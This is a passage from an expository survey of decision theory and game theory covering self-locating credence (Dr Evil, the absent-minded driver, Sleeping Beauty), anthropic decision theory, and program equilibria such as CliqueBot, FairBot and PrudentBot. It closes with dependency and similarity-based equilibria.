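Elga supports the third claim with a variation in which only one man wakes, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that the man who wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because someone would have woken in exactly this state either way. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, even if he was the duplicate and it had landed tails.

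Someone who doubted the principle would also doubt this step. A man who thought himself 80% likely to be Al before taking the coin into account would, on waking, raise his credence in heads from 10% to about 31%. His credence stays at 10% only if he starts with equal credence in being either man, which is what Elga is trying to establish. *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* (Marcoci 2018) makes a different criticism, that the argument contains the same mistake as staying with the first door in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which switching doors is better. Neither objection shows that the principle is false. Dr Evil also doesn't need a credence of exactly 1/2 that he is the duplicate to have reason to surrender, since a worse threat can make up for a lower credence.

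Elga is uneasy about the consequences of this reasoning. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, all in the same subjective state as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. With a hundred such brains and one duplicate made by the Force, he would think himself about 98% likely to be one of his own brains and only 1% likely to be the duplicate. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr Evil could then create millions.

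Dr Evil could defend himself more easily by resolving in advance to ignore such threats. Before the duplication, he is sure that he is the original and doesn't care what happens to any duplicate. If the resolution holds and the Force duplicates him, the duplicate inherits the resolution and suffers, while the original keeps his battlestation. If the Force can foresee this, it has nothing to gain by making a duplicate.

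But the resolution is hard to keep. Once the message arrives, the reader thinks he may well be the one the Force will torture, and under both CDT and EDT he should give in. He refuses only if something binds him to the resolution, or if he follows an updateless theory that still ranks policies by what the original wanted. If he refuses and is the duplicate, he accepts torture for the sake of another man's plans. Armstrong's own principle of consistency over time would not require this, because it exempts copies whose preferences differ from those of the person who made the commitment.

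### The absent-minded driver

A person can face the same uncertainty without being copied, by making a decision twice and forgetting the first time. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

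If he plans to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he arrives at an exit, his credence that it is the first is 3/5. Suppose he also assumes that he will do at both exits whatever he decides now. If he keeps his credence at 3/5, he now prefers to continue with a probability of only 1/3. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. The only plan he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

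Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver could instead treat his other decision as belonging to a "twin-self" whose behaviour he can't alter. Exiting gets him 4 at the second exit and 0 at the first, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit is worth 2, because his twin-self will then take him home one time in three and to the motel two times in three. Continuing from the second gets him 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he is content to randomise as he planned.

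A CDT agent treats a copy this way, and here it leads to the best plan. The driver can also reach that plan by treating both decisions as one, if he changes how he assigns credence. Every trip includes at least one exit, so reaching an exit gives him no evidence about which trip he is on. If he gives each complete trip the same probability as he did in the bar, he again values a policy of continuing with probability p at 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, so he continues with that probability.

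| How the driver assigns credence | What he thinks he is deciding | Probability of continuing that he settles on | Value as judged in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| By counting visits | This exit only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| By counting visits | Both exits | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| By counting trips | This exit only | About 0.74 | 1.32 |
| By counting trips | Both exits | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both ways of thinking about the other decision and don't regard either as universally valid.

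### Two rules for self-locating credence

Philosophers usually discuss these ways of assigning credence using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is to decide what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

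Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world and reasons as if she were chosen at random from the observers who exist in that world, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were chosen at random from all the observers she might be, in any world. There is one possible awakening after heads and two after tails, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Philosophers call those who answer 1/2 halfers and those who answer 1/3 thirders.

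Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants to make as much money as possible in total, and let x be the price. On Sunday she would want her later selves to buy if

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) > 0

which holds for any price below £2/3. What she does on waking depends on her credence and on whether she counts the other purchase that goes with hers if the coin landed tails.

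| | CDT: counts this purchase only | EDT: counts both purchases after tails |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA: heads 1/2** | Pays up to 50p | Pays up to 67p |
| **SIA: heads 1/3** | Pays up to 67p | Pays up to 80p |

Beauty's choices match the Sunday plan if she is a causalist thirder or an evidentialist halfer. SIA allows for the second purchase by making tails more probable, and EDT allows for it by doubling the stake after tails. If she uses both, she counts the second purchase twice and will buy coupons at 75p, losing an average of 12.5p per experiment. If she uses neither, she turns down coupons at 60p that would have earned her an average of 10p per experiment. A causalist thirder and an evidentialist halfer would both buy at 60p and refuse at 70p, so these choices don't show which of the two she is.

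Tewolde and colleagues give the general result for games in which one agent may face the same decision repeatedly. They pair CDT with a general form of thirding, and EDT with "double halving", which keeps the original probability of each complete course of events that includes the decision at least once. Under both pairings, an agent who reconsiders the best plan never has reason to abandon it. Any plan the agent would keep under EDT with double halving is also one it would keep under CDT with thirding.

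The reverse is not true. In one of their games, the agent gets 5 if it goes left and then right at two points it can't tell apart, and also makes the correct choice at a later point. Suppose it plans to take a third option every time, which gets it nothing. A CDT agent has no reason to change, because going left or right just once also gets it nothing. An EDT agent considers changing its policy at both points and sees that choosing left or right at random is worth 5/4. An EDT agent can also get stuck, at a plan worth 1, because doing better would require changing its policy at two different kinds of decision point together.

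### When CDT reaches the best policy

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines how far this success extends to predictors and partners that aren't exact copies. If a predictor is right 75% of the time, an agent should want to be a one-boxer before the prediction is made, since one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a fair coin, fills the box at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. Either is easily high enough for a CDT agent to take one box.

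A harder example involves identical twins who have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and must decide twice whether to testify against Dorothea. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea decides once. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. The twins reason similarly but not identically. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

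1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in just this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder assigns credence 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are then stable under CDT, meaning that an agent who expects to follow one has no reason to depart from it: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy available, worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and cooperating 36% of the time is worth 1.68, the lowest value of any available policy. CDT permits the best policy here but does not favour it over the other two stable policies.

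In the model, every simulation has Dorothea's goals. Dorothea cooperates because she may be a simulation of herself in Theodora's head. This is different from being Theodora, who wants a short sentence for herself. The model therefore avoids the difficulty about selfish twins, but it requires Dorothea to take seriously the idea that she exists inside her sister's reasoning, even if her sister never thinks about her.

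An exact model of this kind is possible only if the other party's behaviour is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. If that behaviour merely varies continuously with the agent's policy, without sudden jumps, models with more and more simulations approximate it, and some sequence of policies that CDT permits in those models approaches the best policy. If the dependence is also differentiable everywhere, the agent can do without simulations. It gives more credence to being a given party the more that party's behaviour responds to small changes in its own. A policy is then stable under CDT exactly when no slight shift towards any act would improve the expected result to first order, and the best policy always meets this condition.

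The method fails when a small change in the agent's probability of acting abruptly changes what the predictor does. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. An agent that expects to follow this policy is confident that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor's simulation, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to abstain anyway. So CDT recommends drinking. The paper proves that no rule for self-locating credence can prevent this, provided that the rule gives some credence to being the real agent and none to situations that never arise.

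A similar failure occurs when copies can't randomise independently. An agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and its simulation have independent coins, each can pick a box at random, and the agent makes 50 cents on average. If they don't, the agent always picks the same box as its simulation, so it should take neither. But a CDT agent in the real room always expects to profit from taking whichever box it thinks its simulation was less likely to choose.

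Even a difference in the twins' shoes can remove the uncertainty that CDT needs here. A twin who sees red shoes on her feet would normally be certain that she isn't the twin in blue ones. The paper therefore allows an agent to give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. "Credence" then seems to mean a weight that makes the causal calculation give the right answer, rather than what the agent believes about where it is.

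### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong proposes deciding such cases without self-locating credences. In his anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, its preferences, and what it knows about how its decisions relate to those of other agents.

For identical copies, Armstrong relies on three principles. First, an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Second, how a problem came about doesn't matter, so copies created from nothing should decide as copies of an earlier person would. Third, if two problems offer the same possible combinations of decisions, with the same payoffs for each agent, the agents should decide alike in both. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to the third principle because it seems to build in evidential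 reasoning. He needs it only for selfish agents, and suggests they might think of it as a deal that each would like everyone to accept.

Under these principles, what Beauty should pay for a coupon depends on what she cares about.

| Beauty's concern | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause, such as protecting a forest | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
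| Herself, as one particular body | £2/3 |
| Herself, as whoever has her mind | £1/2 |

The two kinds of selfishness differ when only one copy exists, as can happen if a coin toss determines whether one woman or two are created. A Beauty who identifies with her body places no value on a world in which only the other woman exists, whereas one who identifies with her mind regards that woman as herself. Disputes between halfers and thirders may therefore be partly about whom Beauty cares about, which people rarely specify when they ask for her credence.

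Armstrong introduces linkings to cover agents that are not identical. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents might reach, such as "we will both do the same". It is self-confirming if both agents, believing it, make decisions that make it true. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe that they will act alike both cooperate, so they do act alike. If they instead believe that they will act differently, both defect, each hoping to exploit the other, and their belief is false. Armstrong also counts the causalist's assumption that the players choose independently as self-confirming, although it leaves both of them worse off.

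An ADT agent is one that would adopt a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking. Suppose each Beauty works for the same cause, and has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value because she likes the colour. At a price of 50p they can safely believe that they will decide alike, because both will buy. At 68p they can't, because if they believed it, a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse.

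The same test separates agents who care about different things. Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher has to bet on whether the universe is small, with one philosopher like him, or vast, with a trillion trillion of them. Under SIA, he is almost certain that it is vast. Under ADT, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he collects only his own winnings. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total welfare accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all his counterparts will make the same bet and their winnings add up. If some of the philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, the two groups will bet differently whatever they believe about each other, so believing that their decisions are linked would not make them linked.

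Armstrong presents ADT as a practical proposal and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory. When several linkings would be self-confirming, the agents may prefer different ones and have to negotiate over which to use. Armstrong doesn't work out how they should negotiate, and assumes that they have an agreed way of dividing the gains. He also leaves aside links that are likely but not certain.

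A self-confirming linking also differs from the match between exact copies. Copies act alike whether or not they believe they will, but two different agents who rely on a linking act alike only while both accept it. Either agent would gain $1,000 by defecting while its partner still accepted the linking. An ADT agent therefore has to know whether the other player would adopt the linking, because a causalist who only pretended to would defect and leave it with nothing.

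## Programs that read each other's source code

Pretending to accept a linking is much harder when the other player can read the agent's source code. In a program game, two designers each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's full text and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the designers collect the payoffs. A program can check whether it faces a copy by comparing the other program's text with its own, and mathematicians can prove what a given pair of programs will do.

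Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither designer could do better by changing only their own program. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each designer's strategy is a program.

### Identical text

The simplest program that achieves cooperation, usually called CliqueBot, compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, Howard described it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Tennenholtz later gave his own version. Programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code, and the computer running the game could also supply CliqueBot with its text, so the program does not need to contain an endless series of nested copies of itself.

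If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each designer gets $1,000,000. If one designer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other designer's CliqueBot defects. The designer who switched then gets at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to switch. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, because neither designer can gain by replacing only their own program.

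Tennenholtz proved that this method supports many other outcomes. In equilibrium, players can reach any pair of expected payoffs that they could produce by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least the amount the other could hold them down to, which is $1,000 here. These payoffs can be unequal. For example, player 1 might always cooperate while player 2 cooperates 90% of the time, which gives them $900,000 and $1,000,100 respectively. Both players can submit the same text and still act differently, because what a program does can depend on which player it represents.

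CliqueBot recognises only exact copies of itself. If one designer adds a comment that has no effect on what the program does, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. The same happens if one designer writes in Python and the other in C++. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but would have to think of every acceptable program in advance.

### Cooperating on proof

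A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does. But if both programs did this, they would keep running each other and never stop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a remedy from Oesterheld's earlier work. The program cooperates at once with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs stop after 1/ε runs on average, and both cooperate. A program that cooperated less often would make this opponent cooperate less often too, which would cost its designer money for any ε below 0.999.

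FairBot cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, so it doesn't need to simulate its opponent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and credited Vladimir Slepnev with first proving that it cooperates with itself.

A proof here is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. FairBot, like the proof-searching form of UDT, uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and logicians can encode any string as a number. Arithmetic can therefore express statements such as "this program outputs 'cooperate' when given that text" and "there is a proof of P".

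FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since a short proof shows what that program will do, and it defects against a program that always defects. Its choice against another FairBot is less obvious. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on a proof that the other will cooperate, and a proof that traced this chain of dependence would never end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question, and about 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

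In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic proves a statement of the form "if P is provable, then P", then by Löb's theorem it also proves P. This tends to surprise people who trust arithmetic, because it means that arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove such a statement for every P. If it could do so when P is "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

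To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □X for "there is a proof of X" and → for "if … then". Arithmetic proves each line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
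| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | Anyone with a proof of both statements can prove each one |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Follows from lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Since arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate, each has the proof it needs, and both do cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline why Löb's theorem holds in this case. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose there is a proof of S. By checking that proof, one can also prove that S is provable, and the two results together prove that both programs cooperate. By line 4, they then do cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This conditional is S itself, so the reasoning above proves S, and both programs therefore cooperate. The argument is finite because it replaces the endless chain with a sentence that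 refers to itself.

The same argument can lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot, and it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But when two CUPODs play each other, the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection, so both defect.

### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

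FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If everything provable in arithmetic is true, as mathematicians generally believe, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. A designer whose program faces FairBot therefore cannot get the $1,001,000 for defecting against a cooperator. The most the designer can get is $1,000,000, which another FairBot obtains, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

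The proof of cooperation depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that they can even use different axioms, including some that contradict each other. But unsound axioms remove FairBot's protection against exploitation. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if 0 = 1 is provable in arithmetic will defect. A FairBot whose axioms include the false claim that arithmetic is inconsistent can prove that this opponent will cooperate, and so cooperates with it.

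FairBot doesn't check whether its opponent resembles it, so *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) counts CliqueBot, but not FairBot, among the equilibria that rely on similarity. Two FairBots make the same choice because each can prove what the other will do, without having to determine whether they are running the same computation. CliqueBot and FairBot each cooperate with their own copies but defect against each other. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's source code differs from its own, so FairBot can't prove that CliqueBot will cooperate and defects too.

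Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", which is closer to how an agent would reason about its copy. Such conditionals misled proof-searching agents that compared policies, but they don't cause errors here. A proof that the program will defect would also prove the conditional, which would make the program cooperate. Sound axioms therefore can't yield such a proof. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, and each cooperates with FairBot.

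### PrudentBot

FairBot gives up $1,000 whenever it meets a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and compare such programs to a cold virus. Nobody thinks a person with a cold should infect their friends in return for the benefit they may get from the virus not making them sicker.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot meet both conditions, and an argument like the one in the table above shows that PrudentBot and each of these opponents cooperate with each other.

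| Designer's program | Opponent has identical text | Opponent is the same program with an added comment | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| FairBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| PrudentBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

PrudentBot's second test needs an extra axiom. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that arithmetic doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Since arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, it then can't also prove that DefectBot cooperates,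 so FairBot must defect.

PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats some third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this general kind can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it considers only how its opponent treats it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator.

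FDT agents had similar difficulty telling a copy from a rock with "cooperate" painted on it. PrudentBot doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, because it checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot, a real program that always defects. But a program that defects only against DefectBot's exact text passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it when it could have gained $1,000 by defecting.

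No program does best against every opponent, because a designer can always write an opponent that punishes that particular program. But several programs that don't depend on exact text do cooperate with one another. Oesterheld proved this for FairBot, PrudentBot, the program that proves a conditional and the program that sometimes cooperates immediately. The result requires only that PrudentBot's second test allow for opponents that occasionally cooperate with DefectBot by chance.

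### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described isn't quite a program, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that always stops, because it searches only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. It isn't obvious that two such programs still cooperate, since the proof that they do might be longer than k characters.

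Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the axioms also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, f(k) is k.

The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers all large values of k. That argument has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular limit requires writing down the number k, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. A limit of a billion characters is only a ten-digit number, so the proof fits easily when k is large.

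The theorem requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, write numbers compactly and use abbreviations. How fast f(k) must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that one of its own proofs is valid. If that length is only proportional to the length of the original proof, as Critch expects for practical systems, then f(k) has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which k itself easily does. The limit must also be above the threshold. Two FairBots limited to proofs of ten characters would defect, because even a simple proof is longer than that.

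Critch's result covers any two programs that are sure to cooperate if a short enough proof shows that their opponent will. The limit on proof length is higher for opponents with longer code. The two programs can have different code and different limits, as long as both limits are large. FairBot may still defect against a program that would cooperate, if that program's code is too tangled for FairBot to prove that it will cooperate within the limit.

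Searching through every string of up to k characters would take impractically long. But Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If the programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. In practice, designers would need a search method that finds such proofs quickly, even for opponents whose code they haven't seen.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify that bounded FairBots cooperate with each other. It also settles what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD with the same limit, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the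 two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proofs, and Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded version exists. Its second test may require a proof that an opponent's search will fail. Even if a search for proofs of up to k characters fails, the shortest proof of this may be longer than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that the axioms yield no contradiction within a given number of characters. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem with its extra axiom, but a bounded program can only raise its limit on proof length.

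### The designer's choice

A designer who accepts CDT can have a good reason to submit FairBot. The designer's choice determines what text the other program reads, and so has a causal effect on what that program does. Suppose the designer has credence c that the other designer will submit FairBot, credence u that the other will submit a program that always cooperates, and otherwise expects DefectBot. Compared with DefectBot, FairBot gains $999,000 in the first case, loses $1,000 in the second and makes no difference in the third. It is the better choice if

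999c > u

A CDT designer should therefore submit FairBot unless unconditional cooperators seem at least 999 times as likely as FairBots. Against these three opponents, an unbounded PrudentBot never does worse than DefectBot. The designer doesn't need to believe that the other designer reasons similarly, or care what the other designer receives. Choosing a program resembles signing the bond before being copied, since in both cases the agent acts early enough to influence the other player's action.

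The results' implications for a program's own choice are less clear. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so a causalist might say that each program should print "defect". Critch replies that this reasoning is misplaced because no program can defect and still get FairBot to cooperate. The causalist can accept this and still maintain that all the relevant effects came from the designer's choice of source code. If someone could change one printout to "defect" after the programs had read each other, the change would earn $1,000 and the other program would still cooperate.

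The possibility of secret changes like this removes the new equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive anything from each other's full text to a similarity score or no information at all. They proved that if each designer can always replace a program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, every equilibrium without randomisation has the same outcome as one in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. The programs can therefore cooperate only if changing what a program does also changes what its opponent sees.

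In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent can't read its copy's code or alter its own. It may know that the two programs are the same, but nothing it does now will change what the copy has read. A CDT agent wouldn't cooperate even if it could read the code, because a proof that the outputs will match gives it no new reason to do so. FairBot needs no such reason, because it follows a rule that its designer chose and never compares the payoffs of its acts. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when they ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

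## Agents that learn how similar they are

Agents often have to judge how similar they are without seeing each other's source code. They may know that the same company trained them both, or they may have seen each other make the same choices many times. Such evidence seldom proves that they are exact copies, but it can help each agent predict the other's choice from its own.

Theories of how such agents behave mostly use the same payoffs as Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, with 0 for the other player. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Under EDT, a player should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 50 percentage points.

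### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently. The game theorist Robert Aumann relaxed this assumption in his correlated equilibrium, where a device draws a pair of acts at random and privately sends each player an instruction to perform their act. This is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. It doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player instructed to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting, which wouldn't change the other player's instruction.

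Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, lets each player's expectations about the other vary with the act under consideration. He starts with a joint probability distribution over what two players, Ann and Bob, will do. It is a dependency equilibrium if every act that Ann might perform has the highest expected payoff conditional on her performing it, and the same is true of Bob. For each act a that Ann performs with positive probability, and each alternative a′,

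Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b), summed over Bob's acts b

where u is Ann's payoff. The condition for a Nash equilibrium has P(b) on both sides instead.

In one family of dependency equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate with the same probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
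| **Ann defects** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Bob cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if Ann does, and with probability x/2 if she doesn't. The difference is always one half, which is just enough to make her two acts equally good, and she expects 1 + x from either. At x = 0 both players defect. At x = 1 both cooperate, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for both of them. (In a second family, one player usually cooperates more often than the other.)

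When x = 1, Ann never defects, so the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore treats the distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every pair of acts has positive probability. Mutual cooperation qualifies as a dependency equilibrium because in one such sequence Bob is unlikely to cooperate if Ann defects. Ann thus cooperates because of a belief about what Bob would do if she defected, and since she never defects, nothing in the game will test that belief.

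Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection still qualifies. In *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) identify the Nash equilibria as the dependency equilibria whose probability tables have rank one. For two players, this means that the rows are proportional, as they are when the players choose independently. Correlated choices can also hurt the players, since some dependency equilibria are worse for them than any Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, and get nothing if they miss each other. In one dependency equilibrium they never meet, because each is sure that whichever concert they pick, the other will go elsewhere.

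Spohn argues that Ann's and Bob's choices can be correlated through a common cause. This is his reply to the objection that each choice seems to depend on the other, which would be a causal loop. An agent's beliefs and desires cause its act, and something else may have shaped both players' beliefs and desires. Spohn had already developed this reply in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (2003) by letting agents include their own decision situations in their causal picture of the world. He used it to defend both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

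*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* considers a further objection, that a player's choice is an intervention from outside the model, so the common cause no longer affects it. CDT treats choices this way. Spohn says that players are free to break the link between them and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. A causalist will reply that a player who is free to break the link gains 1 by doing so.

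Spohn agrees with philosophers who argue that two people in the same situation will act alike and should therefore cooperate, but he thinks their argument is incomplete because mutual defection fits the premise just as well. Hofstadter's argument has the same weakness. Spohn wants cooperation to follow from a general theory of rationality. His rule, which he says most textbooks endorse, is to maximise conditional expected utility. This is EDT's formula, so his equilibria depend on evidential reasoning even though he defends them in causal terms.

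### Policies that see a difference score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows how agents can cooperate without that assumption. Two people each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how differently the two policies make this decision. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate might supply the number. Using this number is much easier for a policy than reading source code, especially if the policy is a neural network, which would otherwise have to process another network at least as large as itself.

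Suppose each policy consists of a threshold, and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each policy and uniformly from 0 to 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates 25% of the time and the second 50% of the time.

If both thresholds are 1, there is no gap and both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9. Their policy then observes a gap of 0.1 plus noise and cooperates 80% of the time. The other policy observes the same gap with its own noise and cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating costs 1, so the first player saves an average of 0.2, but they also lose a tenth of what the other policy's cooperation is worth to them. In the paper's example it is worth 3, so they lose 0.3 and end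 up 0.1 worse off on average. If it were worth 2, they would break even, because the other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as their own.

Here, mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the people submitting the policies. CDT gives each of them a reason to choose a threshold of 1 if they expect the other to do the same, just as it can favour submitting FairBot. Other equilibria also exist. If both players choose 0.3, for example, both policies cooperate 30% of the time, and neither player can gain by changing their threshold. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit policies that always defect.

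The paper's main theorem shows that a single number measuring how different the players are can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to source code, with the same minimum payoff for each player as in Tennenholtz's theorem. However, the theorem allows a different measure of difference for each outcome, and any one measure usually supports far fewer outcomes. The paper describes this as an advantage, because players with many possible equilibria may have trouble settling on one.

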